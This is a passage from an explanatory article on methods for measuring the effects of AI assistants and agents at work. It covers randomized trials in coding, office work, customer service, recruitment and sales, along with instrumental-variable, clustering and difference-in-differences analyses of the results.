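Higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials might bring some of these developers back. But as AI improves, developers give up more by working without it, so this kind of trial will lose more of the people and tasks that matter most to the result.

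### Randomizing access for workers

Researchers can also randomize people, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody then has a reason to hold back particular tasks. However, METR expects more refusals under this design, since developers in the group without AI would have to give it up for all of their work instead of half. The design also needs many more participants, because developers differ a great deal in how much they produce, and those differences largely cancel out only when each developer works under both conditions.

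Large companies can provide enough participants for bigger trials. Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company each gave a random subset of their developers a coding assistant that suggests how to complete a line or block of code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines the three trials, which covered 4,867 developers. Developers who used the assistant completed 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 6% to 46%. Despite the larger sample, this interval is slightly wider than the one METR got from 16 developers working under both conditions, although the studies measured different outcomes.

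The companies ran these trials as part of their ordinary business, so the developers were doing their normal jobs. The results varied between companies, and each trial was too noisy to support many conclusions on its own. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it. Since the tool only completed code, the trials provide little evidence about agents that write a whole feature from one instruction.

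A gain of 26% and a slowdown of 19% don't necessarily contradict each other. METR chose experienced developers who knew their projects well, and they would gain the least if AI helps inexperienced developers most. METR also timed tasks that developers had defined in advance, whereas the companies counted completed tasks. METR avoided such counts because AI can raise them without making anyone more productive.

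Such differences appear throughout the literature on coding assistants. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of these assistants and found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, with a typical study using five. They concluded that the assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not yet allow a simple answer that holds in every setting.

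Outside software development, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, meetings and documents. The trial ran from September 2023 to October 2024, when Microsoft limited each firm to 300 licenses. To take part, a firm agreed to assign at least 50 of its licenses by lottery, with at least twice as many workers as licenses in the lottery.

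The shortage of licenses solved the problem of finding a willing comparison group, because most employees had to go without Copilot anyway. A lottery was a fair way to share out the licenses and took nothing away from anybody. A firm that can buy a license for everyone can't justify a lottery this way. Workers in both groups could use other tools, such as ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding Copilot to whatever they already had.

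The workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Those who received a Copilot license spent 1.3 hours less than the comparison group and replied to about as many email threads as before. Time in meetings did not change, even though workers used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The trial could not test this well because only about 12% of the typical participant's close colleagues had a license. For the same reason, its results may not hold for a firm that gives Copilot to whole teams. A firm that wants to measure the effect on teams should randomize teams, although it will then have fewer units to compare.

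Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. They used records of activity in Microsoft's programs and did not see what anyone wrote, so they could not tell whether email quality had changed. Workers who spend an hour less on email also do not necessarily produce an extra hour's worth of work.

### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Workers who receive a tool do not always use it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a report on the same trial when it covered 56 firms, found that 38% of workers with a license used Copilot in an average week. It is therefore important to separate the effect of offering a tool from the effect of using it.

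Suppose a firm offers a tool to 1,000 randomly chosen employees and not to another 1,000. Employees without the offer average 100 units of work a week, and those with it average 110, so the offer raised output by 10%. But only half of the employees with the offer ever used the tool. If the offer didn't change the other employees' output, the 500 users must have gained an average of 20 units each. If they would otherwise have averaged 100 units like everyone else, using the tool raised their output by 20%.

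The firm could not have found this by comparing users with colleagues who ignored the offer, because the users chose to use the tool and may already have been more productive. Dividing the effect of the offer by the share of people who took it up avoids this selection effect, because chance decided who got the offer. Economists call this an instrumental-variable method. If some employees without the offer get the tool anyway, the firm divides by the difference between the two groups' shares of users. If half of the group with the offer and 10% of the other group use the tool, an offer effect of 10 units implies that the effect of use is 10/0.4, or 25 units.

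The main assumption behind this calculation is that the offer affects output only through use of the tool. Suppose the firm also sent all 1,000 employees who got the offer to a training day, and the training alone raised output by 4 units. The tool would then explain only 6 of the 10 units, and the effect of use would be 12 units instead of 20. Spillovers cause a similar error, for example when employees who don't use the tool benefit from summaries their colleagues made with it. The calculation also assumes that the offer did not discourage anyone from using the tool.

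Even if all of this holds, the 20-unit gain applies only to the people who used the tool because of the offer. The employees who ignored the offer may have had good reasons, so a manager who made the tool compulsory should not expect the same gain from them.

The definition of "use" can change the result as much as any of these assumptions. More than 90% of the workers who received Copilot tried it at least once. If one try counts as use, the effect of use is about 1.4 fewer hours of email a week, only slightly larger than the effect of the offer. Dillon and colleagues instead counted people as users if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Their figures imply that winning the lottery raised the share of such users by about 36 percentage points. Dividing the effect of the offer by that increase gives their estimate of 3.6 fewer hours a week, or 31% of the time spent on email.

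This calculation assumes that Copilot saved no time for a worker who used it in four weeks out of ten. If occasional users also saved time, the calculation attributes their savings to regular users, and the 3.6-hour estimate is too high. The calculation does account for workers in the comparison group who obtained licenses.

A firm deciding whether to buy licenses for everyone should use the effect of the offer, because it will also pay for licenses that go unused. Even this effect may not hold at another firm. Workers used Copilot in an average of 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use, compared with 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted use better than their industry or the kind of work they had done before. Training and management might explain this, but the trial did not measure them.

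### Giving everyone the same task

A fixed task prevents participants from holding back the tasks on which AI would help them most. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a note published on November 30, describes a pilot of this design. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing AI model. The pilot randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

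Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. These hours include only active human time, so waiting while an agent works doesn't count as labor. This addresses one of the problems in METR's late-2025 trial, but it also means that the speedup doesn't measure how much computing each model used.

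The pilot did not need people willing to work without AI, which makes it much easier to repeat as models improve. However, it cannot show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 work twice as fast on this task as people without AI, then people with Fable 5 work about 3.6 times as fast. If tasks take 19% longer with Opus 4.6 than by hand, as they did with the tools of early 2025, people with Fable 5 are only about 1.5 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 halves a person's speed, people with Fable 5 are still slightly slower than people without AI. The last case is unlikely for a model as capable as Opus 4.6, but a comparison of two models cannot rule it out.

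The speedup also depends on the endpoint the researchers choose. People optimizing a program often find the easy improvements first and then make little progress. Suppose participants with Opus 4.6 had reached their best result after five hours and gained nothing in the last three. The calculation would still give 1.8, although participants with Fable 5 had reached the same result only 1.14 times as fast (5/4.4). Plotting progress over all eight hours or reporting the ratio at several levels of performance would reveal this.

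A fixed task also shares some of the limits of a benchmark, especially when a computer can score the result. A 1.8-fold speedup here may not carry over to choosing a research question or explaining a result to colleagues. METR presents the work as a trial of the method, and its notes go through less review than its research posts. The design would be more informative with a range of tasks, including some that need human graders.

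### Keeping a group without AI

Researchers can still get people to work without AI if the trial is short and an employer organizes it. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day trial at a large Indian IT services firm. They randomly assigned 849 employees to work without AI, 2,977 to a coding tool restricted to Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model, and 2,980 to the same tool with stronger Claude models as well. They expected about 5,000 of these 6,806 employees to attend.

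Each employee had two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. The tasks came from an internal application whose code had never been online, so the models could not have seen it in training. Automatic tests hidden from the employees scored the work. One block presented the tasks as formal specifications, and the other as transcripts of interviews in which a non-programmer explained what they needed. One hypothesis is that AI helps less when employees first have to work out the requirements from a conversation, which is closer to ordinary work than a neat specification.

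The design makes it hard for people to avoid the group without AI. The firm removed every participant's existing AI tools without announcing it, and employees learned which group they were in only when they first logged in, so nobody could decide to stay home based on their assignment. An employee could still give up during the day, but under the plan, a task with no submission gets zero points and the main analysis includes everyone who was assigned to a group. An employer can do this with its own staff, but METR can't because it depends on volunteers working on their own projects.

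The comparison with no AI still does not cover everybody. About 2,500 participants were employees, such as sales and marketing staff, who usually could not code. Bennett and colleagues thought it unfair to make them program without help, so they assigned all of them to one of the AI groups and set their score without AI at zero. That score is probably close to the truth, but the estimated benefit of AI for these employees depends on it, and no one tested it. The researchers also removed any task that the strongest available model solved at its first attempt. The remaining tasks are better for studying what a person adds to the AI, but they exclude work that an employee could hand over entirely, so the results may understate what AI saves the firm on an ordinary day.

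## Randomizing the agent in live service

An agent that answers customers or interviews applicants directly is in one way easier to test than a tool for employees, because nobody has to agree to work without AI. The firm randomly selects who meets the agent and gets most outcomes from its own records. Researchers call a randomized trial a field experiment when it takes place in ordinary work, with real customers, staff or applicants.

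Customers share employees, hotel rooms and job openings, so an agent that serves one person can change what happens to another. This complicates a firm's choice of whether to randomize customers, workers or whole sites.

### Customers, workers or sites

Randomizing customers gives a firm the most units to compare. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 shopping, travel and service websites from May to September 2026. A program assigned each of 14.8 million visitors to a group and kept returning visitors in the same one. Some visitors had no agent, some had a sales agent called Javo, and others had an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same chat window and tools as Javo. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

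The 10.0% is the effect of offering the agent, but only about 8% of visitors wrote to it. A comparison among those who did is fair only if the chat windows look identical until the visitor has sent a first message. Javo and the GPT-5.2 agent met this condition, and 8.07% and 8.06% of visitors, respectively, wrote to them. On 20 of the sites, another group could chat with human sales staff, but their window looked different and only 5.80% of visitors used it. Of the visitors who chatted, 11.26% of those with Javo and 11.20% of those with staff went on to buy, book or leave their details. The two sets of visitors may have differed, so these similar rates are weak evidence that Javo sells as well as a person.

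Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and did not register the trial. Under the analysis plan in the paper, Javo counts as no worse than the human staff if it falls short by up to 10%, but the results use a limit of 7%. Javo passes under either limit, but without a dated public copy of the plan, readers can't tell which limit came first. Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent. Together, these results imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less than no agent, a large loss that is hard to explain when 92% of visitors ignored the chat window. Until outsiders have checked the data, the trial is more useful as an example of design than as evidence about sales agents.

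Spillovers between customers can distort a comparison of hotel bookings. Suppose a hotel has 20 free rooms and, without the agent, would sell 10 to each group. If the agent sells 12 rooms to its group, only 8 are left for the other. The agent appears to raise bookings by 50%, but the hotel has sold the same 20 rooms. Tannenbaum planned to record the dates on which hotels sold out and repeat the analysis without them. This would exclude the clearest cases, but not the dates on which only the cheapest rooms sold out.

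Employees' time is also limited. If a firm randomly sent half of each employee's enquiries to an agent, the employee would have more time for the other half and would handle them better than without the agent. The comparison would then make the agent look worse than it is. Randomizing employees avoids this problem, because all of one person's enquiries fall under the same condition. But if all employees draw from one queue, an agent that clears part of it shortens the wait for everyone. The firm would then have to randomize whole sites, and a firm with 30 sites has only 30 units to compare, however many customers it serves.

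### The Alibaba experiment

In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba randomized workers to test an AI agent in customer service for Taobao, its main marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 680,676 chats handled by 647 workers. The agent inferred the customer's problem from order records and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution according to Alibaba's written procedures. A worker supervised it and could take over at any time.

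For the first 14 days of the month, people handled every chat. For the next 17 days, 302 workers had the agent and 345 did not. In both groups, Alibaba labelled chats as suitable or unsuitable for the agent, so the researchers could compare the same kind of chats across groups. Only 5.8% of chats were suitable, and workers with the agent handled the rest themselves.

Wang and colleagues calculated how much each outcome changed between the two periods for workers with the agent, then subtracted the change for workers without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, is common in studies without randomization. Here random assignment had already made the groups comparable, so the method mainly adds precision by removing lasting differences between workers.

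| Chats | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −3.2% | +0.3 points | +0.055 |
| Suitable for the agent | 5.8% | −16.8% | +2.3 points | −0.412 |
| Left to humans | 94.2% | −1.8% | +0.2 points | +0.091 |

All three changes in duration are statistically significant, as are the changes in ratings for suitable chats and for chats left to humans. None of the changes in repeat contacts is significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether customers got their problems solved. However, the confidence interval for suitable chats runs from 0.6 percentage points fewer repeat contacts to 5.2 points more. When the researchers averaged outcomes by the hour rather than by the day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points. The agent may therefore have left a few more customers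 in every hundred with an unsolved problem. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found higher ratings and no significant change in repeat contacts when Alibaba instead gave workers an assistant that only suggested replies.

The rise of 0.091 points in chats left to humans is a spillover, since the agent took no part in those chats. Workers with the agent switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about 6 seconds less per chat on other things. Wang and colleagues infer that the agent freed up the workers' attention. If Alibaba had randomized chats within each worker's day, and the comparison chats had improved by the same 0.091 points, the agent's rating loss would have appeared to be about 0.50 points instead of 0.41.

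The spillover is surprisingly large, though, given how little work the agent took off the workers. It finished only 3,966 chats without help, about 13 per worker over the 17 days. The hourly analysis gives a smaller gain of 0.058 points. Pay could also have contributed, since workers may have had more reason to concentrate on the chats left to humans. Wang and colleagues describe a quality bonus for those chats but mention none for suitable chats.

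The small gain in 94% of chats offset the large loss in the rest. Ratings changed by 0.055 points overall (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.12), so the average probably did not fall. But the effect on suitable chats matters more to a firm that plans to give the agent more of the work. Newer agents may well do better, as this one dates from 2024.

### When humans took over from the agent

Human workers took over about 65% of the chats that the agent started. Software prompted most of these takeovers. One program detected requests beyond the agent's abilities, and another detected signs of frustration. Workers could also step in unprompted.

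To judge how well takeover worked, Wang and colleagues paired each chat that the agent started with a similar one handled entirely by a worker without the agent. They matched the chats on twelve characteristics of the customer, the worker and the chat, including the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message. They found matches for 11,069 of the 11,507 chats.

| What happened | Share of matched agent chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
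|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a technical limit, human took over | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.007 |
| Software flagged frustration, human took over | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Human took over unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.524 |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.858 |

Wang and colleagues estimated durations on a logarithmic scale and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. This table shows converted durations. For example, they report a 64.6% saving for chats the agent finished alone, but the coefficient corresponds to about 48%. The same conversion would reduce the 16.8% saving for all suitable chats to 15.5%.

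The results by type of takeover come from matching, not randomization. Access to the agent was randomized across workers, but whether and how a human took over depended on how the conversation went. Customers who would have lost patience with anyone probably end up in the frustrated group. Their chats are matched with chats that began in a similar tone, many of which stay calm. The fall of 0.928 points therefore combines the effect of the agent and the takeover with the effect of having a difficult customer.

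The bias is probably in the opposite direction for chats that the agent finished alone. These chats may have been easy in ways that the twelve characteristics don't capture. If so, a person would have closed them quickly and received good ratings, so the matched comparison overstates the time saved and understates the loss in ratings.

Even so, the estimates suggest that failed takeovers are not the main reason for the lower ratings. Multiplying each rating change by its share of the chats gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the randomized estimate of 0.41. About two thirds of this fall comes from chats that the agent finished alone. Customers did not return more often after these chats, and Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the agent's communication style more than its solutions.

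After frustration takeovers, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical ones. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions after frustration takeovers, according to a language model's ratings. Wang and colleagues argue that workers make less effort once a chat seems impossible to save, and that earlier takeover would help. This is plausible, but the better results of unprompted takeovers are weak evidence for it, because workers may have stepped in where they expected to succeed. Alibaba could test the idea by randomly varying the level of frustration that triggers the alert.

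### Ratings from 17% of chats

Customers rated only 17% of the chats, but Wang and colleagues show that response rates were similar in both groups, before and during the experiment. This is good evidence that the agent did not change the overall response rate. However, the comparison combines all chats, and the agent could have directly affected responses only in the suitable ones. If the response rate in suitable chats had risen from 17% to 27%, the overall rate would have risen by only about 0.6 percentage points.

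Response rates varied in the matched sample. Customers rated about 23% of the chats in the frustration comparison, including the matched chats handled by humans, and between 15% and 17% in the other three comparisons. If they rated those human-handled chats at the usual 17%, they rated about 30% of the chats in which software had flagged frustration with the agent. Angry customers probably account for more than their share of the ratings. This makes little difference to the average, because such chats are rare. Weighting the four types by number of ratings instead of chats leaves the total fall at about 0.45 points.

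Similar response rates do not rule out differences in who responds. If satisfied customers thank a person with five stars but don't bother to rate software, the agent will receive lower ratings for the same service. The ratings show that the agent did worse among customers who rated it, but the size of the loss among the other 83% is uncertain. Alibaba recorded repeat contacts for every chat, so that measure does not have this problem.

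### Why 680,676 chats carry less information than they seem to

The 647 workers handled about 1,052 chats each. Some workers are quicker or friendlier than others, so one worker's chats tend to resemble one another. A worker's thousandth chat therefore adds less information about the agent than a new worker's first chat.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. They measure how similar observations within a cluster are by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variation in an outcome that comes from differences between clusters. If each cluster has *m* observations and the correlation is *ρ*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

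With an assumed correlation of 0.01, the design effect for Alibaba is 1 + 1,051 × 0.01, or about 11.5, so the 680,676 chats carry as much information as roughly 59,000 independent ones. An analysis that ignored the clusters would produce confidence intervals about 3.4 times too narrow, since their width depends on the square root of the design effect. With a correlation of 0.05, the chats would be equivalent to only about 12,700 independent ones.

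Running the trial for longer has limited benefit. At a correlation of 0.01, one worker can never supply more information than 100 independent chats, so a support desk with 20 workers cannot exceed the equivalent of 2,000, even if the trial runs for a year. To exceed that limit, it needs more workers or a design in which each worker works under both conditions. These calculations apply to average outcomes, and rare harms require much larger samples.

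Wang and colleagues allowed for clustering in their standard errors. They also compared each worker with that worker's own earlier results, which reduces the correlation, so their comparison was more complex than the example. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) describes a trial whose analysis apparently treated all patients as independent, although many shared a nurse and a shift. The trial took place at an outpatient clinic with 2,185 patients and 20 nurses, who switched every four hours between working with a chatbot and working without it. Patients' average satisfaction was 3.91 with the chatbot and 3.39 without, but because of the clustering, this result is probably less precise than it appears.

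### The job-interview experiment

PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, tested an AI agent that interviews applicants by phone. The firm hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied the 70,884 applications it received from March to June 2025. The firm's recruiters worked under both conditions, so clustering matters less.

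A computer randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. The agent received 40,103, human recruiters received 13,557, and the remaining 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardized test, then made the hiring decision.

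| Outcome, as a share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +1.03 points | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +0.99 points | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +0.80 points | +17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the agent led to about ten more offers, ten more job starts and eight more employees who stayed for a month. The percentage increases sound larger because few applicants get a job under either condition.

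The 17% increase in retention comes entirely from more applicants starting the job. Among those who started, 82% were still there after a month in both groups. The study's finding that people interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, instead applies the 6% to people who accepted an offer and started work.

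In a July 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) again report a 12% increase in offers, along with more job starts and higher retention. They also report that the hired workers were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that performance records existed for only some of the hires. The differences in those records were not statistically significant, but such limited data could miss a modest decline.

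Spillovers are possible here too. If the firm had a fixed number of vacancies, an extra offer in the AI group would take a job from someone in the human group, and the comparison would exaggerate the gain in total hires. Jabarian and Henkel argue that client companies had a continuous demand for staff and that recruiters judged each applicant against a fixed standard. But the recruitment sites did have monthly hiring targets, so some displacement may have occurred. About 8% of applicants also applied more than once, and some may have had both kinds of interview.

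When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the agent. They had lower test scores than those who chose a human, so comparing these two sets of applicants would have made the agent look worse because of selection. Researchers can measure the effect of the interviewer by comparing the two groups without a choice, and use the group with a choice to study what happens when a firm offers one.

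Technical faults disrupted about 7% of AI interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. The main results include these cases, as they should to inform a firm's decision about whether to use the agent.

The agent also took over interviews that normally last 10 to 20 minutes, but recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. If review time doubles, the firm saves labor only when a recruiter would have spent longer conducting the interview than reviewing it. For example, if a recruiter needs 15 minutes for an interview and 5 to review it, the agent reduces the total from 20 minutes to 10. If the review also takes 15 minutes, the total remains 30.

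### Who judges quality

Recruiters knew whether a human or the agent had conducted each interview. In the human group, they also judged interviews they had conducted themselves. They gave higher scores to the AI interviews, either because the agent obtained better information or because they were more lenient toward applicants they had not interviewed.

Greater leniency alone is unlikely to explain the results. It would have led to offers for weaker applicants, and a smaller share of offers should then have led to job starts, but the share rose from 65% to 68%. AI interviews also covered more topics, averaging 6.8 versus 5.5. In a survey after the experiment, 61% of recruiters expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality, so there is little sign of a general bias in the agent's favor. Transcript scores from a panel that didn't know who had asked the questions would be stronger evidence,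 although the wording might often reveal the agent.

PSG had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study. Jabarian and Henkel publicly registered the trial as *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) just before it began. They uploaded a corrected analysis plan about two weeks into the trial, and the registry lists both versions.

A health care trial had more serious problems with its ratings. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. Their analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients who used the chatbot on their own had consultations averaging 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it,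 a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%).

Doctors needed about 11 seconds longer to read the chatbot's report than the usual one, which reduces the time they saved to about 24%. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, which is more time than it cut from the consultation. Tao and colleagues also report that participating doctors saw 15.3% more patients per shift, but this figure comes from a comparison with matched colleagues outside the trial, not from randomization.

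The measured consultation times are more convincing than the patients' and doctors' ratings. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, so the extra attention may partly explain why those who had used it rated ease of communication higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. Doctors rated the chatbot's reports at 3.69 for care coordination and the comparison reports at 1.73, but the comparison reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have scored higher.

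In the sales trial, by contrast, auditors reviewed 5,000 conversations without knowing which group they came from. They found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. Hiding the source is easier when comparing two agents than when comparing an agent with a person.

### How long to run the experiment

Customers may try an agent only because it is new. Researchers can check for this by estimating the result separately for each week, as Tannenbaum did over the five months of the sales trial. If the gain shrinks steadily, the early weeks are a poor guide to normal use. Alibaba's 17-day experiment was too short for much of this. The company gave the agent to all workers the day after it ended, so no comparison group remained for a longer study.

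Some effects also take months to appear. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied phone calls to borrowers who had missed a loan payment, using a randomized experiment and a comparison of borrowers on either side of a cutoff. AI callers were much less effective than human callers at getting people to repay. Much of the gap closed when humans took over six days after the missed payment. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later payments. A short study might have concluded that starting with AI did little lasting damage.

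A firm can detect such effects by assigning customers for only a few weeks and then following their records for a year, as long as it treats both groups the same way after the assignment period. For the support desk, the firm would check whether customers served by the agent later disputed more charges or closed their accounts more often than the other group.

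## Using staggered rollouts when nothing was randomized

Firms rarely decide at random who gets an agent or when. They give it to one department in January and another in June, or buy it a year after their competitors did. Researchers can still estimate the agent's effect from these differences in timing, because the people who don't have it yet show how the work was changing without it.

### Difference-in-differences

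Suppose several firms adopt a coding agent in January, and their average weekly output rises from 100 units in the autumn to 130 in the spring. A before-and-after comparison would credit the agent with all 30 units. But a group of firms that will adopt the agent a year later went from 90 to 108 over the same months, and the agent can't have caused that rise. Difference-in-differences, the method applied to the Alibaba experiment, subtracts it from the adopters' rise:

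(130 − 100) − (108 − 90) = 30 − 18 = 12 units

The groups can start at different levels because the calculation uses only changes. However, it assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel, with the adopters also gaining 18 units without the agent. This assumption depends on whether growth is measured in units or percentages. The later adopters' 18-unit gain was a 20% increase. If the adopters would also have grown by 20% without the agent, they would have reached 120 units instead of 118, and the agent added only 10 units instead of 12.

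Comparing earlier trends partly tests whether the two groups would have moved in parallel. Suppose that in the half-year before the autumn, the adopters had risen from 92 to 100 and the later adopters from 88 to 90. The adopters would already have been gaining 6 units more per half-year than the later adopters. If that had continued, half of the 12-unit effect would have appeared without the agent. Similar earlier trends are reassuring, but a difference can be hard to see in noisy data, even a gap that widens by 1% a month and adds up to about 6% in half a year.

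Early adopters often break the parallel trends assumption because firms choose when to adopt. A firm that has just raised money may buy an agent and hire ten engineers in the same month. Managers who like new tools may also be reorganizing their teams. Other firms buy an agent after an unusually bad quarter, and the agent then gets credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

When firms adopt at many different dates, researchers also have to avoid using recent adopters as a comparison group. Suppose an agent adds 10 units to a firm's output in its first quarter of use and 20 in its second. One firm adopts in April and another in July. Between the second and third quarters, both firms gain 10 units from the agent, so subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of zero. Newer versions of the method estimate how output would normally change using only firms that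 don't have the agent at the time. They use that estimate to predict each adopter's output without the agent, then subtract the prediction from its actual output.

### More code without more finished work

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied difference-in-differences to 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a platform that tracks engineering teams' work. Their data cover about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and records from the task tracker Jira. They estimated the effects of AI assistants and AI agents separately.

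| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant); gains above 12% ruled out |

These figures cover whole firms, including developers who ignored the tools, so the gains for regular users were probably larger. The 12% limit is the top of a confidence interval, so finished work may have grown by 5% or even 10% after firms adopted agents, but it grew much less than the amount of code.

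Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption was close to accidental. Before buying such a tool, a firm usually needs a security review, legal approval and a small pilot, and the time these take varies for reasons that may have little to do with the firm's growth. The argument works well for comparing a firm that adopted in March with one that adopted in May, but less well for comparisons with firms that never adopted during the study, which may be run differently.

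The gap between code and finished work could also arise if teams with agents put more work into each task. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no change in the average. They attribute the gap to a bottleneck in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

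Limited review time can absorb the gain from an agent. Suppose a team's developers submit 100 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time for 110. If an agent raises submissions by 23%, to 123, the team finishes only 110, a gain of 10%, and the other 13 join the queue each week. If each review also takes 12% longer because the agent's code needs more correction, the reviewers have time for only 98, slightly fewer than the team finished before it had the agent.

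The evidence supports this account, but it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from a shortage of reviewers and how much from worse code. A firm would need to know, because it can fix a shortage by giving more people time to review, but worse code requires changes in how developers use the agent. Measuring how long a pull request waits separately from how long someone spends reading it would help distinguish the two causes. Timing could also explain part of the gap in finished work, because many firms had probably used agents for only a few months by March 2026, and large projects take longer than that.

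When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. That could still be true of the released software if reviewers catch the faults before release, which would also explain how they spend their time. Jellyfish supplied the data and checked the later manuscript for confidential information but did not review the scientific content.

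### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two agents that run from the command line, a text window for typing instructions to the computer. They were Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot CLI, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than they would have without these agents (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so this is the effect of adding a command-line agent to older AI tools.

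Murphy-Hill and colleagues built the counterfactual from engineers who never used either agent. The adopters were engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5. The researchers randomly split a sample of the non-users into ten groups and calculated each group's daily merged pull requests per engineer. They fitted a statistical model to the 461 days before the rollout to predict the adopters' daily average from those of the ten groups. The estimated effect is the difference between what the adopters merged over the next 115 days and what the model predicted.

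To test the method, the researchers repeated the analysis with a pretend rollout on October 6, 2025. They estimated an effect of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. This is good evidence that the method does not produce a 24% gain in an ordinary period without a rollout. The test can't rule out that something else changed for the adopters in January, such as the start of a large project.

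This test doesn't address a weakness in the comparison group. An engineer who moved into planning in February, or went on long leave, would merge fewer pull requests and have little reason to try a coding agent. Such engineers are more likely to end up among those who never used one, which lowers the model's prediction and makes the agents look more effective.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also studied how Copilot CLI spread among engineers who did not have Claude Code. They compared engineers with and without colleagues who had used the tool in the previous two weeks. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager had used it, and 54% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues with whom the engineer regularly exchanged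 code reviews had. The study cannot distinguish between engineers copying their colleagues and people with similar interests working together.

In either case, adopters are concentrated in certain teams, so one team's deadline can change the output of many adopters at once. Colleagues without an agent may also have to review the extra pull requests. If reviewing them cut these colleagues' output by 5% and the model's prediction fell by the same proportion, the true gain would be about 18% instead of 24%.

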